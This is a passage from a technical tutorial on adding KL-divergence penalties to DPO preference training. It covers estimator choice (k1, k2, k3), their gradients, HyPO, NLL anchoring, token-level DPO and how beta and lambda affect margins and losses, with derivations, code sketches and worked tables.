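The direction also determines which model's responses are used to compute the penalty, as Lambert notes about post-training in general. Reverse KL uses the policy's own responses, and the policy changes at every step, so the training loop has to keep generating new ones. Forward KL can be used offline because its responses come from the reference, which never changes, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data*. Its gradient is $-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$, so it amounts to the term on sampled reference responses that Huang and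 colleagues examined.

Another approach changes the divergence inside the DPO loss instead of adding a penalty. In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) rederived DPO from objectives that use other divergences. With forward KL, for example, the implicit reward becomes $-\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ instead of $\beta$ times the log-ratio. The resulting loss still depends only on the pair's two responses, so A and C still tie.

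A KL penalty takes the least compute when it is calculated on the chosen and rejected responses already in the batch. At each position in these responses, the training code can compare the full next-token distributions of the policy and the reference model. This gives the exact per-token KL in either direction, but only for prefixes in the dataset. Open Character Training, a recipe for giving a chat model a persona, adds a per-token KL penalty to DPO. Token-level DPO instead puts its per-token divergences inside the reward margin.

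A penalty on dataset text also covers some changes to responses outside the dataset. Suppose the odd response in policy C opens with a token that no dataset response opens with. The comparison at the first position includes every token in the vocabulary, so the penalty rises when that token's probability jumps from one in a million to 90%. But the policy could also change how it continues after that token, and this would not affect the penalty, because no dataset response begins that way.

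### One token or the whole vocabulary, a sum or an average

The KL divergence between two models' responses breaks up by position:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Each term on the right is a per-token KL, which code can compute exactly by summing over the vocabulary. Using only the log-ratio of the token that actually occurs takes less computation. For responses sampled from the policy, this estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, note that it can be negative, although a KL divergence never is. To fix this, they use Rao–Blackwellisation, a standard statistical technique that replaces a random quantity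 with its conditional average. Here it means keeping the sampled prefixes and using the exact per-token KL after each one.

*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows with two examples why a single token's ratio is a poor guide to how far the distribution has moved. If a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100, yet the distribution has hardly changed. If it falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is close to 1, yet a fifth of the probability is now on other tokens. Reverse KL computed over two outcomes, that token or any other, is 0.004 in the first case and 0.43 in the second. The paper limits movement from the policy that generated the samples rather than from a frozen reference, but the arithmetic is the same. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), also on reinforcement learning, compares the models on the $k$ most likely tokens,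 which is a compromise between using one token and using the whole vocabulary.

The formula above sums the KL over positions, so a penalty that averages over them needs a different $\lambda$. For a 200-token response with a KL of 0.05 at every position, the sum is 10 and the average is 0.05, so a weight of 0.001 on the sum has the same effect as 0.2 on the average. The sum also gives longer responses more weight.

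### Two versions in code

The first version uses dataset text and the whole vocabulary, with reverse KL at each position.

```python
# batch: prompts with their chosen and rejected responses
logp = log_softmax(policy(batch))           # [responses, tokens, vocabulary]
with no_grad():
    logq = log_softmax(reference(batch))    # same shape

kl = (logp.exp() * (logp - logq)).sum(-1)   # one number per position
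penalty = (kl * response_mask).sum(-1).mean()
loss = dpo_loss(logp, logq, batch) + lam * penalty
```

Computing the KL divergence over the full vocabulary at each position in the preference data requires no generation, and DPO already runs the policy on this text. The drawback is memory use. With 16 responses of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, each model's array holds 1.6 billion numbers, or 6.4 gigabytes at four bytes each, not counting intermediate results. Processing the positions in chunks reduces peak memory use.

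The penalty also makes it impractical to precompute the reference model's outputs. Standard DPO needs only one stored number per response. Storing full distributions for 60,000 pairs of this length would take about 24 terabytes at two bytes per number, so in practice the reference model stays in memory.

The second version measures reverse KL on responses that the policy has just written.

```python
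with no_grad():
    y = policy.generate(prompts)            # new responses, no labels
    logq = reference.logprob(prompts, y)    # summed over tokens
logp = policy.logprob(prompts, y)           # summed over tokens

log_ratio = stop_gradient(logp - logq)      # treated as a constant
penalty = (log_ratio * logp).mean()
loss = dpo_loss(policy, reference, batch) + lam * penalty
```

This version keeps only one log-probability per token, but the reference model must again stay loaded because the responses are new at every step. Generating them takes most of the time, since the policy produces one token at a time. When Song and colleagues added a penalty of this kind, training took four to five hours instead of one to two on short summaries, and 18 hours instead of three on general chat.

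Only the gradient of `penalty` matters in the second version. Its value is not a KL divergence, so there is little point in logging it.

### What k1, k2 and k3 do as losses

Many libraries offer a choice of three estimators, which the researcher John Schulman described in a 2020 blog post. Let $\rho=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ be the log-ratio of a response sampled from the policy. Then

$$k_1=\rho,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12\rho^2,\qquad k_3=e^{-\rho}-1+\rho$$

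The average of $k_1$ over the policy's responses is reverse KL by definition. The average of $k_3$ is also reverse KL, because $e^{-\rho}=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ averages 1 under the policy. The average of $k_2$ is close to reverse KL only when the two models are close. In the earlier example with three cities, $k_1$ and $k_3$ both average 0.076, which is the reverse KL, while $k_2$ averages 0.037.

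Practitioners often prefer $k_3$ because it is never negative and usually less noisy than $k_1$. But in the city example, $k_3$ has a variance of 0.44, compared with 0.07 for $k_1$, because $k_3$ is 6.7 for the rare answer "Melbourne". Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that the variance of $k_3$ can be infinite.

A good estimate of reverse KL is not necessarily a good loss. Reverse KL depends on $\theta$ through both the quantity being averaged and the probability of sampling each response. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it misses the second dependence. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found the resulting error in published pseudocode and open-source projects.

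The derivation needs one identity. Because probabilities always sum to 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]=\sum_y\pi_\theta\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta}{\pi_\theta}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta=0$$

The true gradient of reverse KL follows from the product rule, and the identity removes its second part:

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta\,\rho=\sum_y\rho\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta+\sum_y\pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\rho\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]$$

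Now differentiate each estimator with the responses held fixed. The reference is frozen, so $\nabla_\theta\rho=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, and the averages over the policy's responses are

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta k_1]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]=0$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta k_2]=\mathbb{E}[\rho\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

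$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta k_3]=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-e^{-\rho})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

As a loss, $k_1$ adds noise and no pull towards the reference. The estimator with the wrong value, $k_2$, has the right gradient for reverse KL. The second code version above has the same gradient as $k_2$. And $k_3$, whose value estimates reverse KL, trains the policy on forward KL. (Tang and Munos attach the word "reverse" to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, so it is safer to compare papers by the order of the arguments.)

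On a single response, $k_2$ and $k_3$ differ in the factor that multiplies $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. When this factor is negative, gradient descent raises the response's probability. If a response is a tenth as likely under the policy as under the reference, the factor is −2.3 for $k_2$ and −9 for $k_3$. For policy C's odd response, which is 900,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference, it is 13.7 for $k_2$ but just under 1 for $k_3$. So $k_3$ has a strong effect on responses that have become much less likely than under the reference, but only a weak effect on those that have become more likely.

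Experiments in reinforcement learning support this, though the size of the effect varies. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5B model on mathematics and found that $k_1$ as a loss gave almost the same training curves as no penalty, while $k_2$ held the policy closer to the reference than $k_3$ did. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained 7B and 8B models, and $k_1$ as a loss made training unstable in several runs. Using $k_3$ as a loss was stable, but the models did worse on every test than those trained with the correct reverse-KL gradient. When Tang and Munos trained an 8B model that stayed near its reference, $k_3$ and the correct gradient performed alike. They differed when the 8B model was trained to imitate a 70B one, starting far from it, and $k_3$ made little progress in reducing reverse KL.

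None of these studies used DPO, but the identities don't depend on the rest of the loss. Either $k_2$ or $k_3$ will probably work if a DPO run stays close to its reference, but they are not interchangeable if it drifts far.

Applying $k_2$ to each token separately and summing the results can give the wrong gradient for reverse KL. An early token changes what the policy generates next, so it affects reverse KL at every later position, and a token-by-token loss omits that effect. Squaring the log-ratio of the whole response includes it but makes the gradient noisier. Tang and Munos reduce the noise by multiplying each token's gradient only by the log-ratios from that position onwards. In their imitation experiment, the versions that included later effects reduced KL faster than the best token-by-token loss.

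Reusing old samples also biases the gradient with all three estimators, because the identity holds only if the responses come from the current policy. This affects a run that generates responses once and trains on them for many steps. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes this bias as generally smaller for $k_2$. It also defines a hybrid with the value of $k_3$ and the gradient of $k_2$, so that the logged number estimates the same divergence that training reduces.

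### A mistake to avoid on dataset text

DPO code already computes the log-ratio of each chosen response, but adding the mean of these log-ratios to the loss as a "KL" penalty lowers the probability of every chosen response. The gradient of the mean is the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ over the dataset. If the responses were sampled from the policy, the mean would be $k_1$ and the identity would make its expected gradient zero, but the policy did not write the dataset responses. The penalty also has no minimum, because it falls without limit as the probabilities of the chosen responses approach zero.

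The faulty penalty can also overpower the DPO loss. DPO pushes the chosen response up with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, while the penalty pushes it down with weight $\lambda$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.02$, the upward push starts at 0.05 but falls below 0.02 once the margin passes 1.39, so the net push becomes downward. The reward margin can still grow because the loss pushes the rejected response down harder. The resulting drop in the chosen response's likelihood looks like likelihood displacement, but the penalty causes it.

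Applying $k_2$ or $k_3$ to dataset responses is safer, because both are smallest when the log-ratio is zero. They then penalise change but do not estimate KL. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, $k_3$ on tokens from any other source remains non-negative but estimates neither direction of KL divergence. The whole-vocabulary version avoids this problem because it computes the exact average over next tokens, without a sampled token.

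### HyPO and the coverage problem

The most developed case for using the policy's own samples comes from Song and colleagues. Their argument turns on coverage, meaning how much probability the reference gives to the responses that another policy might produce. Global coverage with constant $C$ means that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

for every policy, prompt and response. Suppose DPO's implicit reward, with the prompt-dependent term restored, has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference's responses. Song and colleagues prove that the DPO policy's score on the KL-penalised reward objective then falls short of the best possible score by at most the order of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For language models this guarantee is nearly empty. If the policies include one that always gives the reference's least likely response, $C$ is at least the number of possible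 responses, which is astronomically large even for short texts.

They also prove that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage. Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference policy gives nonzero probability only to the first two. The implicit reward is too low by the same small amount on both. An error of 0.01 at $\beta=0.1$ makes each response $e^{-0.1}=0.905$ times as likely as it should be, and the missing 9.5% of probability goes to the third response. Reverse KL is then infinite, because the third response has zero probability under the reference. The error doesn't change the DPO loss, because it is equal on both responses and cancels from the margin.

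A second construction from the same paper does not need probabilities of exactly zero, which a real language model never assigns. All responses deserve the same reward, and the implicit reward is correct for all but one, which the reference model gives once in 10,000 tries. If the implicit reward of that response is too high by 10, the root-mean-square error is only 0.1 because the response is so rare. At $\beta=0.1$, however, the policy gives that response practically every time, so reverse KL is about 9.2 and forward KL about 91.

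RLHF requires less coverage from the reference policy than DPO does. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the reverse KL of the optimal policy is at most $2R'/\beta$, which is 20 for $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. The reference therefore has to cover only policies within that limit. The coverage constant for those policies is never larger than $C$ and may be far smaller. DPO has no such limit, since nothing bounds its implicit reward on responses outside the data.

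Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) restores the limit on reverse KL. In its ideal form, it minimises the DPO loss while keeping reverse KL at or below $2R'/\beta$. Song and colleagues prove that this version needs only local coverage, as RLHF does. Since $R'$ is unknown, the working algorithm replaces the constraint with a penalty whose weight, $\lambda$, is tuned. The proof does not extend to arbitrary values of $\lambda$. A limit on KL can also still allow large probability ratios, as Song and colleagues acknowledge and Huang and colleagues' work on the chi-squared divergence suggests.

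Each training step of HyPO does the following:

1. Take a batch of preference pairs and compute the DPO loss.
2. Sample two new responses per prompt from the current policy.
3. Compute each new response's log-ratio, summed over its tokens, and subtract the log-ratio of the other response to the same prompt, which reduces noise without biasing the gradient.
4. Multiply the result, held constant, by the response's log-probability, weight it by $\lambda$ and add it to the loss.

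The new responses need no labels or reward model. Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on TL;DR summaries, using one pass through the data and $\beta=0.05$ for both, with $\lambda=0.0001$ for HyPO. They used GPT-4 to measure win rates and averaged the figures over three runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
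| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The fall in KL is much larger than the variation between runs. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where the standard deviation was about 2.5 points for each method. HyPO also stayed closer to the reference than DPO over five passes through the data. However, its policy is still far from the reference. A reverse KL of 27 means the policy's summaries are typically about $e^{27}$, or 500 billion, times as likely under the policy as under the reference.

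In a second experiment, Song and colleagues fine-tuned the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, the win rate adjusted for length was 26.0% for the starting model, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, the average was 8.10 for the starting model, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO. The HyPO run also penalised response length, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the KL penalty, and the summarisation experiment is better evidence of that effect. In the summarisation experiment, HyPO's win rate was still below that of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. They suggest that a separately learned reward may generalise better.

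### Negative log-likelihood as a different anchor

A common alternative to a KL penalty is to keep some supervised fine-tuning in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

The added term is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the chosen responses. It adds almost no computation, since DPO already computes those log-probabilities. Apart from a constant, it is the faulty penalty on dataset text with its sign reversed, so it pushes up the probability of every chosen response.

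Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, added a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term to DPO when training a model on its own correct and incorrect chains of reasoning. Without the term, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell during training, most clearly when the model had already had supervised training on them. With it, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Supervised training alone made both more likely. Over several rounds of the full method, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 55.6% to 81.6%. The NLL term accounts for only part of that gain, because the method also uses new training data in each round.

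Meta adopted the term for Llama 3, with a weight of 0.2, to preserve the desired formatting and to stop the chosen responses from losing probability (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Meta also removed formatting tokens from the DPO loss, because it had seen models repeat themselves at the end of a response or stop abruptly. Those tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected response, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once.

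There is also a theoretical argument for the term. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) derives it from a pessimistic objective, in which the policy has to do well under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data reasonably well. This reward function can assign a low reward to any response on which the data provide little information. Solving for the best policy against it gives a preference loss plus a supervised loss on responses from a chosen baseline policy.

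The NLL term contains no reference model, however. It holds the policy to the chosen text, and the policy may move as far from its starting checkpoint as that text requires. The three policies show the difference:

| Added term | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.19 | 0.55 | 12.1 |
| Forward KL | 0.75 | 0.52 | 2.67 |
| NLL of the chosen response | 4.61 | 0.69 | 4.61 |
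| Log-ratio of the chosen response (the mistake) | −2.30 | 1.61 | −2.30 |

Lower values are better. The NLL term is much lower for B, where the chosen response gained probability, but is the same for A and C because the odd response is not in the data. Reverse KL distinguishes C from A and B, and is slightly lower for A than for B. A developer mainly worried about likelihood displacement therefore has good reason to try the NLL term first, while one worried about behaviour outside the dataset needs a penalty that covers it. The loss can also include both terms.

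## What does the penalty do to the training loss and the reward margin?

A KL penalty usually reduces the reward margin and raises the DPO loss, because it penalises the changes in probability that separate the preferred response from the rejected one. The size of the effect depends on the direction of the divergence and on both $\lambda$ and $\beta$. The case of a prompt with only two possible responses can be solved exactly.

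### Two responses and a forward KL penalty

Suppose the reference gives the chosen and rejected responses a probability of 0.5 each. Let $D$ be the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The two reference probabilities cancel, so $D$ is also the log-odds of the chosen response under the policy, which gives it with probability $\sigma(D)$. The reward margin is $\beta D$ and the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta D)$. The forward KL is

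$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{\sigma(D)}+\tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{\sigma(-D)}$$

and its derivative with respect to $D$ is $\sigma(D)-\tfrac12$. The DPO loss therefore pushes $D$ up with strength $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta D)$, while the penalty pulls it down with strength $\lambda(\sigma(D)-\tfrac12)$. Training comes to rest where the two are equal:

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta D)=\lambda\big(\sigma(D)-\tfrac12\big)$$

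The push starts at $\beta/2$ and fades towards zero as $D$ grows. The pull starts at zero and rises towards $\lambda/2$. They must cross exactly once, so there is one resting point for every positive $\lambda$. With $\beta=0.1$:

| $\lambda$ | $D$ | Reward margin | Probability of chosen | DPO loss | Forward KL | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.4 | 2.94 | almost 1 | 0.051 | 14.0 | 0.192 |
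| 0.1 | 2.65 | 0.265 | 0.934 | 0.569 | 0.70 | 0.639 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.550 | 0.683 | 0.005 | 0.688 |

At $\lambda=0.01$ the rejected response keeps a probability of about $1.6\times10^{-13}$. At $\lambda=1$ the policy has hardly changed, and the DPO loss is close to its starting value of 0.693. The policy ranks the chosen response higher in all three rows, so a metric that only counts correctly ranked pairs would be 100% for each.

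At the weak-penalty end of the table, the pull is close to its ceiling of $\lambda/2$, and the margin settles near $\log(2\beta/\lambda-1)$. Cutting $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.001 would raise the margin only from 2.94 to 5.29. At the strong-penalty end, $D$ is roughly $2\beta/\lambda$, so doubling $\lambda$ roughly halves the distance the policy moves.

### Reverse KL in the same case

Reverse KL behaves differently because it is bounded here. Even a policy that always gives the chosen response only doubles that response's probability, so reverse KL cannot exceed $\log 2\approx0.693$. The penalty's gradient with respect to $D$ is $\lambda D\,\sigma(D)\,\sigma(-D)$, which peaks at about $0.224\lambda$ near $D=1.5$ and then decays almost as fast as $e^{-D}$. At $\beta=0.1$ the DPO gradient decays only about as fast as $e^{-0.1D}$, so for any $\lambda$ it is larger than the penalty's gradient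 in magnitude once $D$ is large enough.

| $\lambda$ | $D$ where training stops | Reward margin | DPO loss | $D$ beyond which the margin grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none | no limit | falls towards 0 | any |
| 0.1 | none | no limit | falls towards 0 | any |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.073 | 0.657 | 2.91 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.683 | 4.82 |

When $\lambda$ is below about 0.206, the push exceeds the pull at every $D$, so the penalty only slows the growth of the margin. At $\lambda=0.1$, the penalty cancels about half of the push near $D=1.6$ but less than 1% of it at $D=10$.

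When $\lambda$ is above 0.206, the two forces balance at two values of $D$. Gradient descent with small steps from the reference stops at the smaller one, which is a local minimum of the loss. The larger one is the top of a barrier. If a large step or updates from other training pairs move the policy past it, the margin starts growing again and the penalty no longer reverses the growth. For $\lambda=0.3$ the barrier is at $D=2.91$, where the policy gives the chosen response 95% of the time. The total loss is 0.676 at the local minimum but approaches $0.3\log2=0.208$ far beyond the barrier. For $\lambda=1$ the loss is 0.688 at the local minimum and approaches 0.693 far beyond the barrier, so the local minimum is also the global minimum.

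Forward KL grows without limit as the policy's probability for a response approaches zero, as with "Melbourne" in the three-city example, while reverse KL stays finite. When the policy is close to the reference, both divergences are about $D^2/8$, so the rows for $\lambda=1$ agree.

### What two responses leave out

With only two possible responses, any probability that the rejected one loses goes to the chosen one. So likelihood displacement can't occur, and a policy can't put most of its probability on a response outside the data, as C did.

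The example also makes both responses very common. Suppose instead that the reference gives each of them a probability of $q$ and spreads the rest over other responses. If the policy could set a separate score for each response, the forward KL penalty could pull the rejected response back up with a strength of at most $\lambda q$. When that limit binds, the margin settles near

$$\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\lambda q}-1\Big)$$

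which is the weak-penalty formula from before when $q=0.5$. For $q=10^{-6}$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, the margin is 11.5 instead of 0.020. A long response is usually far rarer than one in a million, so the values of $\lambda$ in the tables do not carry over to a KL computed on whole responses.

In practice, KL penalties limit the reward margin more than this calculation suggests. A network uses the same parameters for all responses, so penalising changes to its probabilities on common text also limits how they can change on rare text. A per-token KL compares next-token probabilities, which are much larger than the probabilities of whole responses. The two-response case also assumes that training continues until the gradients of the preference loss and the penalty balance. A short run at $\lambda=0.01$ might end long before $D$ reaches 29.

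### Raising lambda and raising beta

With a fixed reward, a larger $\beta$ keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. In the DPO loss, $\beta$ also scales the margin, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, so a larger $\beta$ makes the push $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta D)$ stronger at the start and makes it fade at a smaller $D$.

In the two-response case with forward KL, raising $\lambda$ always moves the resting point closer to the reference, but raising $\beta$ can move it closer or further away. In the next table, $\lambda$ is fixed at 0.1.

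| $\beta$ | $D$ | Reward margin | Probability of chosen | DPO loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.008 | 0.600 | 0.689 | 0.691 |
| 0.1 | 2.65 | 0.265 | 0.934 | 0.569 | 0.639 |
| 0.5 | 4.45 | 2.22 | 0.988 | 0.103 | 0.257 |
| 1 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 0.955 | 0.047 | 0.134 |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 to keep the policy closer to the reference model would instead move it further away here. The reward margin also rises in every row, even where $D$ falls, because the margin includes $\beta$ as a factor.

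The same rise and fall can appear with no separate penalty at all. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, supposes that training effectively stops once the push drops below some tolerance $\tau$, which stands for noise in the updates, a decaying learning rate and the limited length of a run. The policy then stops at

$$D=\frac1\beta\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\Big)$$

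This is the weak-penalty result with $\tau$ in place of $\lambda/2$. It predicts almost no learning when $\beta$ is below $2\tau$, the most movement from the reference model when $\beta$ is near $4.6\tau$, and less movement beyond that. Kruzhilov tested the prediction by training a 4B Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, using plain stochastic gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. The final KL per token was 0.83 at $\beta=0.002$ and 0.54 at $\beta=0.01$, and runs with $\beta$ below 0.002 barely moved from the reference. The initial gradient was proportional to $\beta$ to within about 2%.

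Most developers use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales gradients to a similar size. Kruzhilov calculates that it hides this effect for ordinary values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.2. With a separate penalty, AdamW rescales the combined gradient of the DPO loss and the penalty, so the point where the two gradients cancel does not change and the trade-off remains.

Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the DPO loss by $\beta$ and subtract a constant so that the loss starts at zero. This leaves the minimiser of plain DPO unchanged but removes $\beta$ from the front of the gradient. Anyone who adds a KL penalty to this version must also divide $\lambda$ by $\beta$ to keep the same trade-off. Writing $\lambda'$ for the new weight, the resting point near the reference is approximately

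$$D\approx\frac{2}{\beta+\lambda'}$$

In this form raising either coefficient holds the policy closer, which is what people tend to expect of $\beta$ in the first place.

### Why total losses are not comparable

For any given policy, the total loss rises with $\lambda$ unless the divergence is zero. The lowest achievable total therefore never falls as $\lambda$ increases, whatever the model or data. Choosing $\lambda$ by the final total loss would always favour the smallest value tried. In the forward KL table, that is the row where the rejected response has almost no probability.

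Comparisons across $\beta$ also fail because $D$ is multiplied by $\beta$ before the loss is computed. In the last table, the policies at $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta=1$ give the chosen response 93% and 95% of the time, yet their total losses are 0.639 and 0.134. Their values of $D$ are similar, so most of the difference in loss comes from $\beta$.

Kruzhilov found that this can conceal large differences between real models. Two runs on UltraFeedback, one with $\beta=0.01$ and the other with $\beta=0.02$ and half the learning rate, had nearly identical validation DPO losses. But their KL from the reference differed by a factor of about three, and their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points. In the same kind of comparison on HelpSteer3, KL differed by a factor of about ten.

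The logged penalty may also contain an arbitrary constant. *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024), which applies preference training to models that generate actions, splits forward KL into a cross-entropy and the negative entropy of the reference. The entropy is fixed, so code can leave it out without changing the gradient. In the two-response case, this would add $\lambda\log2$ to the total loss, so at $\lambda=1$ the logged total would be 1.381 instead of 0.688 for the same policy.

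The DPO term on its own is easier to interpret. At a fixed $\beta$ it depends only on the log-ratio gaps, so it can be compared across runs with different $\lambda$ if they use the same pairs. The penalty is expected to raise the DPO loss as $\lambda$ increases. Whether the penalty is still worthwhile depends on how good the responses are at a given distance from the reference model. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares methods in this way, at the same KL budget.

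### Token-level DPO

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, put a divergence inside the reward margin instead of adding it to the loss. Their method, TDPO, uses what they call sequential KL, which follows a given response and sums the per-token KL over its positions. The version in their loss is

$$K(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

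Each term is a forward KL over the whole vocabulary, computed on text from the dataset.

The derivation treats every token as a separate decision. After each prefix, the policy should choose tokens with a high advantage, meaning those that lead to more reward than the reference's average choice. A reverse KL penalty with weight $\beta$ limits how far the policy departs from the reference at that position. The optimal next-token distribution has the same form as the optimum in ordinary DPO, except that its normalising sum depends on the prefix. The chosen and rejected responses have different prefixes, so these sums no longer cancel when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's.

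They cancel at each position instead. The advantage of a token is its value minus the average value under the reference, and the same normalising sum appears in both. What remains is $\beta$ times the token's log-ratio, minus $\beta$ times the average log-ratio under the reference. That average is the forward KL with its sign reversed. Adding up over a response gives

$$\beta\big(\rho_\theta(x,y)+K(y)\big)$$

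A reverse KL penalty in the objective has thus produced a forward KL term in the loss. Write $m$ for the ordinary reward margin, and $K_w$ and $K_l$ for the sequential KL on the chosen and rejected responses. The first version of the method has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO1}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(m-\beta(K_l-K_w)\big)\Big]$$

The sign of $K_w$ creates a difficulty. The loss falls when $K_l$ shrinks, which restrains the policy on the rejected response. But it also falls when $K_w$ grows, so gradient descent drives the policy away from the reference on the chosen response. Zeng and colleagues explain that this speeds up training, and say that they preferred stability. Their second version therefore treats $K_w$ as a constant when computing the gradient, and adds a weight $\alpha$:

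$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO2}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(m-\alpha\beta(K_l-\mathrm{sg}[K_w])\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}$ stops the gradient through $K_w$, but the value of $K_w$ still affects the loss. If the policy diverges faster on the rejected response than on the chosen one, the quantity inside the sigmoid falls and the pair gets more weight in the gradient.

TDPO2 differs from a separate penalty in an important respect. Let $m_2$ be the quantity inside its sigmoid. The gradient for one pair is

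$$-\sigma(-m_2)\big[\nabla_\theta m-\alpha\beta\,\nabla_\theta K_l\big]$$

The same factor, $\sigma(-m_2)$, multiplies both terms, so the restraint weakens along with the preference signal as the pair separates. With the paper's defaults of $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the weight on $K_l$ starts at 0.025 and then falls, whereas a separate penalty has a constant weight $\lambda$.

The two-response case shows the consequence. Let each response be a single token. Both sequential KLs are then the same number, since both describe the first position, and TDPO1 becomes identical to DPO. Under TDPO2 the net push on $D$ is

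$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta D)\Big[1-\alpha\big(\sigma(D)-\tfrac12\big)\Big]$$

At $\alpha=0.5$ the bracket never falls below 0.75, so the margin still grows without limit, but up to a quarter more slowly. The margin has a resting point only if $\alpha$ exceeds 2. At $\alpha=5$ this point is $D=0.85$, where the policy gives the chosen response 70% of the time. Longer responses have different prefixes, and the correction can have more effect on them.

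Zeng and colleagues first tested the method on IMDb, a collection of film reviews. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue reviews with positive sentiment, used a sentiment classifier as the reward, and plotted reward against sequential KL during training. For the same divergence, TDPO1 achieved more reward than DPO, and TDPO2 achieved more than TDPO1. Under DPO, sequential KL rose much faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones. TDPO2 kept the two closer together and controlled divergence better than TDPO1. The researchers also tried values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 5, but used 0.5 for the remaining experiments. Larger values restrained divergence more but made the reward harder to improve, which fits the two-response case, where a resting point appears when $\alpha$ is above 2.

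The second test used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and Anthropic HH, a dataset of conversations with human preference labels. It measured diversity by sampling 25 responses per prompt and computing the predictive entropy, which is higher when the responses vary more.

| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with forward KL in its derivation | 54.71% | 4.708 |
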